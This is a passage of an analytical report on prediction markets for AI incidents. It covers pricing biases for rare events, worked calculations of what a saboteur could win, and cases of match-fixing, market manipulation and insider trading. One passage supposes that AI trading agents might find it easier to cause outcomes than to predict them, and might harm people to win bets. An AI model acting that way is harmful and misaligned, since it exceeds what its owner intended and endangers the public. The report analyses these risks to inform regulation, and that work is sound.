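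Part of the cause may be that traders disagree. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski, in which traders bet all their money on whichever side looks better to them. If they all have the same amount of money and YES costs 4 cents, the market balances when 4% of them buy YES and the rest buy NO. That same price is compatible with very different average beliefs. If the YES buyers think the chance is just over 4% and everyone else thinks it is zero, the average is about 0.16%. If the YES buyers are certain of disaster and everyone else puts the chance just under 4%, the average is nearly 8%.

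Real traders rarely stake everything, and under less extreme assumptions the price equals the average belief. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce Kalshi's pattern by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overrate small chances.

The bias is small in some markets. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied bets on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Two days ahead, cheap shares were overpriced by only about 0.9 percentage points, and a trader who bought NO against them throughout July 2026 would have lost 0.23% after fees. But bettors on AI disasters would lack the professional forecasts and daily results that weather bettors have. An error of 0.9 points, which hardly matters for tomorrow's temperature, would also make a one-in-a-thousand risk look like one in a hundred.

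YES shares in contracts on AI companies may be more overpriced than average, since Bartlett and O'Hara found YES overpriced at every price level in single-name markets. Hedging could raise the price further. A hospital group that would badly need money after an attack might pay 5 cents for a YES share even if it thinks the chance is 3%, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The spread between buying and selling prices also makes the probability harder to estimate. A trader who sells YES at 2 cents could gain 2 cents or lose 98, and will want a margin for that risk. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) puts the spread on Polymarket's cheapest contracts at 13–18% of the price.

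### What waiting does to the price

Buying NO ties up nearly a dollar per share until settlement, as it did for Ben, so the longer the wait, the less reason traders have to correct a YES price that is too high.

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the market settles in three years, and a savings account earns 4% a year. A NO share will pay 99 cents on average. A trader could get the same 99 cents by depositing 0.99 ÷ 1.04³, or about 88 cents, in the savings account today, so NO isn't worth more than that. Because YES and NO prices add up to $1, YES can trade near 12 cents, twelve times the true chance, and nobody can profit by correcting it.

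A buyer who knew the odds would pay less than a cent for YES, so any higher price must come from other buyers, such as gamblers, hedgers or people who are badly frightened. Informed traders would have no reason to bet against them. The table gives the highest YES price, in cents, that can persist for this reason.

| True chance | Settles in 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
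| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 33.1 |
| 1 in 20 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 35.8 |

Something like this happened in a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that NO traded on Polymarket at around 96 cents for months, which left YES at about 4 cents. Traders may just have wanted a return of about 4% for locking up their money for most of a year, so the YES price doesn't show that they saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

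Gebele and Matthes used near-certain contracts to estimate how much traders charge for waiting. The prices of these contracts usually imply less certainty the further they are from settlement, and adjusting for the charge removed 48–88% of that pattern. Traders' money also stays locked up after everyone knows the outcome, until the exchange formally settles the contract. An accident contract that depends on a federal investigation could tie up traders' money long after the accident.

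Both exchanges now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected long-dated markets. If the catastrophe contract earned 4%, NO would be worth about 99 cents to a trader whose alternative is a savings account, and most of the distortion would disappear. A trader who expects 7% a year from the stock market would still pay only about 91 cents for NO, so YES could still trade at about 9 cents.

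Few long-dated contracts have settled since the interest began, so Maresca tested the policy in a simulation with AI models as traders. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added an error of only 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Page and Clemen's earlier study of real trades on the exchange Intrade found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Maresca acknowledges that AI traders may be more rational than human ones, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than of how much it helps.

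### Extinction and averted disasters

The price of a contract on human extinction can't tell us the probability of extinction. Suppose a trader who thinks the chance is 50% has to choose between a NO share at 90 cents and 90 cents in the bank. If humanity dies out, both are worthless. If it survives, the share pays $1 and the bank pays 90 cents plus interest. A trader who thinks the chance is one in a million should make the same choice. Since a YES share can never pay, the price depends on interest rates and not on the risk.

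A market on a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would have a milder version of this problem. Many YES holders would survive, but the exchange might not, and dollars might not buy much. These risks push the price of YES down, while the cost of waiting for the market to resolve allows it to rise, and an outsider can't tell which effect is larger.

A price that helps prevent an attack can also make a market's record look worse. Suppose YES in the hospital contract jumps from 1 cent to 30, the hospitals respond by fixing the weakness, and no attack comes. Analysts often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 30-cent price scores 0.09. A price that stayed at 1 cent would have scored 0.0001, even though it would have given the hospitals no warning.

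Traders who expect the hospitals to respond will also sell, which pushes the price back down, as in Ted's example of the terrorist plot. Paired contracts might avoid this problem. The price of one would estimate the chance of an attack if the hospitals install the fix by March, and the price of the other would estimate the chance if they don't. The exchange would refund all bets on the contract whose condition wasn't met.

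Even these prices could mislead. If hospitals tend to install the fix only after seeing signs of trouble, attacks may be more common among those that install it. Traders will price the contracts accordingly, and the fix will seem to make attacks more likely. Metaculus has experimented with conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that the people who might use the answers haven't done so.

### One in a thousand or one in a million

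According to Peter's summary, Hanson defended markets on terrorist attacks by arguing that they could be useful even if they did no more than separate a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. This is a good answer to much of the evidence above about accuracy. A security chief with 10,000 sites to protect needs to know which few should have a guard, and prices would still point to the right ones even if they were all twice too high, showing a 0.1% risk as 0.2%.

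But the price of an ordinary event contract can't show even this difference. The two risks in the table above would be priced only about a tenth of a cent apart, however long the wait, and Kalshi's lowest price, 1 cent, is ten times the larger risk. The stakes also become very lopsided when the risk is tiny. At a price of a millionth of a dollar, a trader who spends $1 on YES gets a million shares, and somebody has to lock up $999,999 for the chance to win that dollar.

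A question that compares industries would work better. An exchange could ask which industry will suffer the first AI incident that kills 100 people, and refund everyone if there is no such incident by 2030. YES might cost 50 cents for transport, 20 cents for health care and 2 cents for farming. Most of these prices are large enough to be informative, and traders would wait equally long for a payout whichever industry they bet on, so the delay would distort the ranking less. The prices would not show how likely such an incident is, but they would help an official decide which industry to examine first.

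### Who would act on the price

A price is useful if it could change somebody's decision. Suppose a hospital group can hire a night security team for $200,000 a year, and the team would halve the chance of an attack that costs $20 million. The team is worth hiring if the chance of an attack is above 2%. But if the true chance is 1%, a one-year contract that pays no interest can trade between about 1 and 4.8 cents, so the price could lead the group to either decision. A jump from 1 cent to 10 cents in a week would be more useful, because interest rates and traders' taste for long shots don't change that fast.

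Some people act on such prices. Asterisk names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of the markets on the 2026 Iran war, and its reviewer cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about covid from Metaculus. But no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's covid markets, and a decade of well-calibrated Metaculus forecasts has had minimal effect on institutions.

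The reviewer also found no news story that had begun with a prediction market. A subject has to be in the news before it attracts enough traders, so the markets help people monitor known risks but not detect new ones. This is a serious limit for AI. A market could probably track a wave of AI-run attacks on hospitals once it had begun, but a warning would be most useful before the first attack.

Officials may also ignore good information. Peter objected to Hanson that much of what politicians call counterterrorism spending goes to pork-barrel projects. He thought public prices would make such waste more politically damaging, though he couldn't tell whether the effect would be large enough to matter. A public price might similarly embarrass an AI company that ignored a danger, though this hasn't been shown.

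### Forecasters without a market

Surveys and forecasting sites are other ways to seek the same information, without offering a payout. Diercks and colleagues found that professionals predict interest rates several months ahead about as well as Kalshi's traders do. The comparison is harder on other subjects. Asterisk's reviewer found too few shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus, and concluded that the exchanges haven't been shown to be any more accurate.

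Unlike traders, forecasters don't have to lock up money, so they can answer questions about AI catastrophes in 2050, or about extinction, without the distortions described above. But their answers on rare events are as hard to check as market prices, and forecasters have less reason to be careful with answers that nobody can score.

AI forecasters may soon make both groups less necessary. FutureSearch, the company that Asterisk's reviewer runs, entered AI systems in a play-money prediction market in January 2024, and they did better than most human traders. Those systems used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which are now long out of date. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI systems would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The reviewer has a commercial interest in AI forecasting, but the practical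 case for it is strong. An AI system can rank 10,000 hospitals by risk without any gamblers, and a hospital manager can ask it to explain the ranking.

However, it can't use information it can't find. A technician who knows that the backups don't work may never have written that down, but a payout might persuade him to reveal it.

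## Whether payouts would lead people to cause incidents

The technician who knows that a hospital's backups don't work could profit from an event contract by buying YES shares because he expects an attack, or by buying them and then helping an attacker get in. Daschle raised the second possibility in 2003, and Hanson's comparison with paid informants is not an answer to it.

### When a bet would pay for a crime

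The objection rests on a short calculation. A person will cause an incident to win a bet if

*W* > *C* + *qF*

*W* is the amount he expects to win on average, and *q* is the chance he gets caught. *C* is the cost of acting, which includes his time, his equipment and the sum it would take to overcome his conscience. *F* is the penalty in dollars, meaning the most he would pay to avoid prison and keep his winnings.

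Suppose someone expects to win $16,000 by betting on an incident and then causing it. Causing it would cost him $2,000, and he would pay $1 million to stay out of prison. The plan is worthwhile to him only if he thinks his chance of getting caught is less than 1.4%, or about one in 70, because at that chance the expected penalty equals his $14,000 net gain.

For most people, *C* alone is far larger than anything they could win, but the objection requires only a few exceptions among potential traders. People also have to estimate the four quantities themselves, and they may get them wrong. Someone who badly underestimates how likely the police are to catch them might cause an incident even when the bet is a bad one.

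### How much a saboteur could win

The winnings are easiest to calculate in a market run by a logarithmic market maker, a pricing formula that Hanson devised. It always offers to sell both YES and NO shares, and raises the price of YES slightly with each YES share it sells. A number *b*, in dollars, sets the market's depth. For every *b* YES shares that people buy, the odds of YES (the YES price divided by the NO price) grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

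Suppose a saboteur finds YES at price *p* and buys until it reaches price *r*. With ln standing for the natural logarithm, the rule about odds gives the number of shares he ends up with:

*n* = *b* · ln[ *r*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *r*)) ]

The price rises as he buys, and the shares cost him *b* · ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)] in total. If the event happens, he collects *n* dollars, which leaves a profit of *b* · ln(*r*/*p*) after the cost. If it doesn't happen, he loses what he paid.

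Someone certain to cause the event should keep buying until the price is almost $1. With *r* close to 1, his profit approaches

*b* · ln(1/*p*)

If *b* is $10,000 and YES starts at 1 cent, that comes to about $46,000. He can get most of it without a large stake. If he stopped buying when the price reached 50 cents, he would spend $6,831 and make a profit of $39,120. Pushing the price from there to 99 cents would cost another $39,120 and add only $6,831 to the profit.

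Most saboteurs can't be certain of success. If the chance of success is *s*, the average profit is largest when he stops buying at *r* = *s*, because beyond that point each share costs more than it returns on average. His expected gain is then

*b* · [ *s* · ln(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) · ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)) ]

The first part is the profit if he succeeds, multiplied by the chance of success, and the second is the loss if he fails, multiplied by the chance of failure. If *s* is one half and the other numbers are unchanged, the expected gain is about $16,000. The table gives the expected gain for other cases, with *b* still at $10,000.

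| YES price before he buys | Certain to succeed | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $23,000 | $5,100 | $0 |
| 1 cent | $46,000 | $16,100 | $1,400 |
| 0.1 cents | $69,000 | $27,600 | $3,700 |

A saboteur who buys shares at 1 cent, each of which could pay a dollar, raises the price by buying, so a long shot returns much less than 100 times the stake. An attempt that will probably fail earns very little. The gain is proportional to *b*, however, so a market ten times as deep offers ten times the reward.

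By the same formula, a researcher who discovers that the chance of an attack is 5%, when the market price implies 1%, can expect to make $413. Someone who can prevent the attack for certain would buy NO and make about $100, since NO already costs 99 cents. A saboteur with an even chance of success can expect to make 39 times as much as the researcher and about 160 times as much as the protector. People who hold NO shares have a reason to prevent an attack, and together they stand to lose as much as the saboteur gains. But each has only part of that sum at stake, and they don't know which hospital to guard.

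Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another, so a saboteur who bets that an incident will happen can win only what others have bet against it. That isn't much in most contracts on wars or bank failures. Kalshi limited each member's position to $25,000 in a contract on the number of disease cases. The forum post *How much danger should we accept from prediction markets?* estimates that, under this limit, one person could have made about $15,000 by helping the disease to spread.

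### Would anyone sell him the shares?

Traders who know that somebody could deliberately cause the event might refuse to sell YES shares cheaply, which would shrink the reward for causing it. This argument is correct in principle, but for rare events a higher price makes less difference than one might expect.

Suppose the natural risk of an attack is 1%, and traders come to believe there is also a 2% chance that a saboteur will attempt one, with a 50% chance of success. The overall risk is now 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%, so the price of YES doubles. The saboteur's expected gain falls by only a fifth, from $16,100 to $12,800. Half of the new price reflects a danger that exists only because of the market, which makes the price less useful to a hospital that wants to know its ordinary risk.

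The price could rise further. If acting and the expected penalty would cost this saboteur $10,000 in total, he loses interest once YES costs 3.5 cents. But traders will keep the price there only if they think the chance of sabotage is about 5%. If they become sure that nobody will try, they sell, the price drops back toward 1 cent, and sabotage becomes profitable again. Wary traders can therefore make sabotage less common, but they can't prevent it entirely.

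Sellers can do more by refusing to trade, which reduces the market's depth. That would protect the hospital, but it would also leave nobody for the honest researcher to trade with. And sellers don't always leave, since what they win from careless bettors may cover their losses. A market on a rare disaster may also need a subsidized automated market maker, which sells to anyone at the price its formula sets, even if the buyer looks suspicious.

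### Harm done for a stock market gain

Stock markets have offered similar rewards for much longer. On 11 April 2017 a man identified as Sergej W. bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club. He had bought put options on the club, which rise in value when its share price falls. The blasts injured a player, Marc Bartra, and a police officer. A court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018).

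Reports differ on how much the Dortmund bomber spent and how much he hoped to make. Prosecutors said he had spent about €26,000 on options and hoped to make half a million, according to Business Report's *German man sentenced to 14 years in jail for bomb attack* (2018). The broadcaster UATV puts the options at about €44,000. The Irish Times' *Borussia Dortmund bus was bombed to cash in on shares*, which describes the charges before the trial, mentions a €78,000 loan and a hoped-for gain of up to €4 million. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that he said he had expected a few tens of thousands of euros. He misjudged the bet, because the club's shares rose after the attack.

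The trades also helped the police catch him. He had left letters that pointed to Islamist terrorists, and the police briefly believed them, until his bank contacted investigators. Somebody using the internet connection at the team's hotel had bought 15,000 options a few hours before the bombing. The police arrested him ten days after the attack. The purchase was visible before the bombs went off, but nobody understood what it meant in time. This is evidence against the hope that potential victims could use a saboteur's bets as a warning.

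Hanson thinks such crimes are too rare to worry about much. In *Market Sabotage is Rare* he points out that anyone could bet against a company's shares and then burn down its factory, yet people almost never do. He found two failed attempts. In 2002 a systems administrator planted destructive code in the computers of the brokerage PaineWebber after buying put options, but he lost money and got caught. In 2010 somebody poisoned the chief executive of a European company after betting against its shares, but the victim survived and police caught the poisoner. The closest Hanson found to a success was criminals selling a company's stock before stealing its data or locking its computers for ransom.

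The best-known search for trades of this kind followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators looked into people who had bought put options on airline shares shortly beforehand. A commenter in *Small game fallacies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the investigators didn't find these buyers guilty, but that the records would have exposed a guilty one. Hanson adds that the 9/11 Commission found no trades that profited from advance knowledge. The hijackers' organization evidently had other reasons for the attack, and a payout would probably have made little difference to it.

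Hanson's list omits the Dortmund bombing, and it can't include a saboteur whose fire was mistaken for an accident. Even so, a large number of successful attacks on listed companies would be hard to hide, so he is probably right that they are rare. In DW's *Dortmund attacker's profit motive* (2017), an expert on market crime similarly called such acts very rare but not unique.

The implications for event contracts are less clear. Hanson concludes that sabotage happens only where one person can trade with his own money, do the harm himself and feel fairly safe from detection. He expects less sabotage on prediction markets because they hold less money, except where an event is much easier to influence than a company's share price. Many event contracts are on such events. One of his readers objected that stock traders are wealthier and more cautious than gamblers, and that racehorse poisonings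 would be a better guide than poisonings of executives.

### Match-fixing

The history of sport supports that reader. A forum post, *What are prediction markets?*, treats sports betting as the one large test of whether people act on a bad incentive. It describes the case of Jontay Porter, a basketball player for the Toronto Raptors. People could bet on whether he would get more than 4.5 rebounds in a game, and his associates bet heavily that he wouldn't. Porter got three, said he was injured and left the court. The NBA found out because a betting site noticed the unusual volume of bets.

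The post argues that a player with fewer accomplices would have avoided detection, and that many others probably have. Similar scandals in tennis, cricket, rugby and football make this guess reasonable, though nobody can count the fixes that went undetected. The post also points out that Porter was earning hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so a payout might tempt a college athlete even more.

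In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for bettors. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) uses the case to explain why contracts on narrower events are easier to corrupt. A pitcher controls each pitch completely, and he throws many bad ones by accident, so a deliberate one looks normal. But the result of a game depends on dozens of people, and a player who tries to lose can't be sure that nobody on the other side is doing the same.

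People can also influence markets on their own behavior. Macey and Enriques recount how the head of a cryptocurrency exchange ended an earnings call by reading out every word that people had bet he might say. The former congressman George Santos traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, while posting misleading messages about his plans to move the price. The CFTC made him give up $17,570, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the agency has warned exchanges that contracts on what a person will say or which events they will attend carry a heightened risk of manipulation.

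Santos's fine is a weak deterrent. If the $17,570 was his profit, he would have kept it had nobody noticed, but he was caught and lost $17,500 overall. Ignoring the ban and the embarrassment, such a bet is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 50%. A saboteur who hurts people faces prison, but that threat works only if the police can find him.

### Interference on prediction markets in 2026

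The clearest evidence of people changing outcomes on a prediction market comes from a Bitcoin contract that Polymarket launched in February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Traders can change that outcome by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of the window rose by about 50%. Prices then partly reversed within seconds, which wouldn't have happened if the trades had reflected real news.

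The late trades changed which side won. A side with a market probability of 90% or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a large burst of trading went against it. Dai and colleagues identify 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months and broke even in the others. Those accounts made about $10,000 each on average, which is roughly the size of the reward that the formula gives for a fairly shallow market.

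In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price instead of the price at a single instant, and the bursts largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that the researchers picked out made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 over an equal period afterwards. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected those accounts for their winnings, and lucky traders usually do worse later. The end of the bursts is better evidence that people manipulated the outcome for profit and mostly stopped when the change made it unprofitable.

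French officials suspect that someone tampered with a temperature sensor to win a bet on the weather. On 15 April 2026 the sensor, at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, recorded a sudden spike that no other station nearby picked up. It had recorded a similar spike on 6 April. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a Polymarket trader made $21,398 on 15 April by staking $119 on a warm day, about 20 times the trader's usual bet, and later deleted the account. The national weather agency told the news site DL News that it had filed a complaint, based partly on physical findings on the sensor. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ.

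The contract paid on the reading of one instrument in a publicly accessible place, so whoever was responsible only had to interfere with the instrument, not change the weather. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport. A contract on AI incidents that relies on one public database would have the same weakness, because a convincing false report could trigger a payout without a real incident.

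Nobody has shown that a bettor started a wildfire, though people have worried about it since traders staked $1.2 million on the California fires of 2025. *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes a retired arson investigator, Ed Nordskog, who found that a number of arsonists had set fires near the casinos they visited. This suggests that some arsonists gamble, but not that they set the fires to win bets. The article also notes that the share of Oregon's fires caused by people rose from 52% to 56% in a year, but campfires and power tools could explain such a rise as easily as arson. The concern is still reasonable, because fires are easy to start and their causes are hard to trace.

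### The assassination market

The extreme version of the problem is an assassination market, where people bet on whether, or when, a named person will die. The idea is usually traced to a 1990s essay by Jim Bell. One killer can decide the outcome, and YES shares are cheap because few people expect the victim to die on any particular day.

The reply about wary traders also fails for assassination markets. In an ordinary market, people who buy NO want to win, so they withdraw if they suspect sabotage, which makes the reward for it smaller. In an assassination market, some of them may want the victim dead and buy NO in the hope of losing. Their stakes work as a bounty that any killer can collect by buying YES, and the two sides never have to communicate. The more people hate the victim, the larger the bounty becomes.

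No exchange in the report's examples lists such a contract, and investigators could trace the payments on any exchange that verifies its customers' identities. The thought experiment matters because milder contracts share some of its features. Macey and Enriques describe bets on whether a named official will resign, or a coach will lose his job, as closely related to the bet on a death. A contract on whether one named company's AI will cause a fatal accident would also attract people who want the accident to happen, such as a rival company or an investor who has bet against the company's shares. Either could buy NO, expecting to lose the money, to tempt somebody else to cause the accident. A contract on the whole industry would give them much less reason to do so.

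### What this means for AI incidents

The four contracts invented earlier, on an accident, a misuse, a catastrophe and a yearly total, would tempt people to very different degrees.

The misuse contract is the most dangerous. It pays if attackers use an AI agent to break into any US hospital group and the group has to turn away emergency patients. A saboteur could choose the least protected group and attack from abroad, where he is unlikely to be arrested. He could also fund the bet himself and work alone, so he would meet all three of Hanson's conditions for sabotage. Macey and Enriques put contracts on website outages and power cuts in a separate class, "sabotage-payoff contracts", partly because complete outsiders can sometimes cause the event. The misuse contract belongs in that class. The saboteur's one difficulty is that the contract pays only if the FBI publicly describes the AI agent's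 role, so investigators would have to work out how the agent was used without finding him.

An outsider would struggle to profit from the accident contract by causing a crash. The contract pays only if a crash kills ten people and federal investigators attribute it to a fault in the self-driving system, so sabotage that they discovered wouldn't pay. The company's employees are a greater worry. Like the baseball pitcher, an engineer could leave a fault in place on purpose without doing anything that looks unusual, because engineers often overlook faults by accident. But few engineers would let ten strangers die for the sums in the table above, and the bet would also have to go unnoticed during the close scrutiny that follows any fatal crash.

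One more incident is unlikely to change whether a contract on the yearly total pays, unless the count is near the threshold. Suppose the database has counted 495 incidents by mid-December, the contract pays above 500, and YES costs 40 cents. Someone who could be sure of causing six more would gain about $9,200 if *b* is $10,000, far less than the $46,000 for an event priced at 1 cent. If the database counts every minor failure, they could also do it without seriously hurting anyone. So the contract would probably lead to some cheating near the end of a close year but give people little reason to do great harm.

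A payout is unlikely to lead somebody to cause a catastrophe. Killing 1,000 people is expensive and difficult, the search for the culprit would be enormous, and anyone willing to do it probably wants something other than $46,000. A large enough disaster might also leave no working exchange to pay the winner and little for him to spend the money on. But the contract also pays if an incident does $100 billion of damage, and the exchange, the banks and the saboteur could all survive a loss of that size.

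AI agents could make sabotage more likely in all of these cases. A human saboteur has to come across a contract on something he can cause, but an agent with a trading account and internet access could compare every listed contract with its own abilities, and might find events that cost almost nothing to bring about. It could then act on many contracts too small for a human to bother with. If the agent harmed somebody in the process, that harm would itself be an AI incident.

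The owner needn't intend any of this. Someone might tell an agent only to make money on prediction markets, and the agent might discover that changing an outcome is easier than predicting it. The threat of prison, the main deterrent in the inequality above, wouldn't deter an owner who didn't know what the agent was doing. This danger is an inference from what agents can do, since none of the cases described here involved an agent that traded on an outcome and also acted to change it.

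### What criminals can already earn

An event contract may add little temptation if criminals can already make more from the same attack in other ways. A contract changes someone's decision only if the attack would be unprofitable without it but profitable with it. If *V* is what they can earn from the attack in other ways, then *V* must be below *C* + *qF*, and *V* + *W* must be above it.

One alternative is short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price. Suppose a successful attack on a listed hospital group lowers its share price by 5%. The saboteur who spent $6,831 on YES shares would make $39,120 from the attack. To make as much by short selling, he would have to sell about $780,000 of borrowed shares, and a broker would want a large deposit first. Put options need less money, but even the Dortmund bomber hoped for only about 19 times his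 stake, on the prosecutors' figures, while the bettor in Paris made 180 times the amount staked.

A saboteur could make more by short selling than by buying an event contract, because far more money is available in the market for a large company's shares than in any current contract on a disaster. But short selling is riskier. A share price depends on everything investors know about a company, and it may rise after an attack, as Borussia Dortmund's did, whereas an event contract pays out if the attack happens. So a wealthy saboteur would still do better on the stock market, while somebody with a few thousand dollars would find an event contract cheaper and more certain. He could also use one to profit from harm to a public hospital or a city's bus service, which have no shares to sell.

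For attacks on computer systems, the more important comparison is with extortion. Suppose a gang thinks there is a 30% chance that a hospital group will pay a $1 million ransom. The attack is worth $300,000 to the gang on average, and a bet worth another $16,100 would add about 5%. Few gangs would be so undecided that this would persuade them to attack, though many might take the extra money for an attack they had already planned.

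The bet matters more when the victim won't pay. If hospitals agree to refuse all ransoms and keep to it, extortion stops being worthwhile. But an event contract would still pay an attacker who had bought YES, and the hospitals couldn't prevent this, because the money comes from the people who bought NO.

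## Insiders, leaks and false signals

Someone can profit from an AI incident without causing it. An engineer who knows that her company's product is likely to fail can buy YES before anyone else finds out. If the rules allow this, company secrets leak into the price, and she may earn more by staying quiet than by getting the fault fixed. If the rules forbid it, traders have to judge the risk from outside the company, and the price may add little to what newspapers have already reported. A price that seems to reflect inside knowledge may also be misleading, because people with a reason to deceive others can trade too.

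### What insiders could tell the public

The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets would help the public and policymakers track what happens inside AI laboratories, because they draw out insiders' private information as well as combining what is already public. It suggests subsidizing the most important markets. As an example of prices influencing a big decision, it cites the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024, though his party also had polls and a televised debate to consider.

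The author concedes several drawbacks. Some information is dangerous to release, and people who expect leaks may change their behavior for the worse. For example, a laboratory might show its test results to fewer of its own safety staff. The markets could also make laboratory employees richer at everyone else's expense, since the employees know more and have better AI to trade with. The author still thinks more transparency would help overall.

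The argument is strongest when a company is hiding a danger. An employee who would never risk her job by calling a reporter might still buy a few thousand shares. But she would face the same problem as a trader who knows of a terrorist plot, because her YES shares would pay out only if the harm happened.

Suppose a safety researcher finds a flaw that has a 50% chance of causing an incident if nobody fixes it. A YES share costs 1 cent, and the market uses the pricing formula from the previous section, with *b* at $10,000. She buys until the price reaches 5 cents, which gets her 16,507 shares for $412.

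| What she does next | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Says nothing and keeps the shares | $7,841 |
| Tells a reporter, and sells when the news lifts the price to 30 cents | $2,364 |
| Tells her employer, who fixes the flaw | −$412 |

Many people who found a flaw in an AI system would report it whatever the consequences for themselves, but a market on AI accidents pays them most if they bet on an accident and keep quiet. Outsiders would then see only a rise in the contract's price, say from 1 cent to 5 cents, which a rumor or a few gamblers could also have caused.

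### The soldier who bet on a raid

The best-documented case of alleged insider trading on a prediction market involves a military secret. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, helped plan the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that he used what he knew about the raid to bet on Polymarket. He has pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

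The CFTC alleges that Van Dyke signed a confidentiality agreement on 8 December 2025. Later that month he tried and failed to open an account at a regulated US exchange, and joined Polymarket instead. Between 30 December and the night of the raid he bought about 436,000 YES shares in a contract on whether Maduro would lose power by the end of January. He paid $32,538, an average of 7.4 cents a share, and made more than $404,000. He bought over half of the shares in three purchases between 8:30 and 10 p.m. on the last evening.

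His buying hardly showed in the price. YES stayed below 13 cents from 29 December until 1:15 on the morning of the raid, apart from a momentary jump to about 22 cents the evening before. The price had drifted down in the days when he began to buy. YES cost 37.5 cents when President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 a.m. and 95.5 cents four minutes later.

This casts some doubt on the idea that insiders' trades inform the public. Polymarket's traders were willing to sell hundreds of thousands of shares at low prices, so one well-informed buyer had little effect on the price. In the shallow market of the researcher's example, spending the same $32,538 would have pushed the price from 7 cents to about 96, but the buyer would have made only about $26,000. An insider can therefore earn more in a deeper market, but his trade reveals less because it moves the price less.

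Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so people can learn more from individual bets than from the price. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets there on unlikely war outcomes win 52% of the time. A foreign analyst who spotted such a bet could put the chance of the event at about half, even while the price implied 7%. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this as broadcasting secrets to the world. But the secret may reach only those who study individual accounts, which a hostile government has more reason to do than a newspaper reader.

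A winning long-shot bet doesn't prove that anyone leaked information. The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's successful bets on Senate races, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) described a broader trading history that suggested other explanations.

### When trading on a secret breaks the law

The Justice Department and the CFTC brought cases against Van Dyke in April 2026. These were each agency's first cases alleging insider trading on a prediction market, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026).

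One of the CFTC's charges is under its Rule 180.1, which forbids fraud and deceit in connection with swaps, futures and certain other trades. (In US law, a swap includes a contract whose payout depends on an event with possible economic consequences.) The rule doesn't mention insider trading. The CFTC argues that Van Dyke had nonpublic information that would have affected the price, that he owed the government a duty to keep it confidential, and that he deceived the government by secretly using it for himself. Two more charges are under the "Eddie Murphy rule", named after the star of *Trading Places*, a film about a stolen crop report. That rule bans trading on misappropriated government information.

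LexBlog notes that prosecutors could bring similar charges against people who trade on corporate secrets. An obvious candidate would be an engineer at an AI company who has signed a confidentiality agreement and then bets on an accident at the company.

But the rule prohibits deceit, not trading on better information. An independent security researcher who finds a flaw by testing a product at home may have no duty to keep it secret. More worryingly, a company that trades on its own secrets isn't betraying a confidence, so the rule's wording seems to leave an AI developer some room to bet that its own products will fail.

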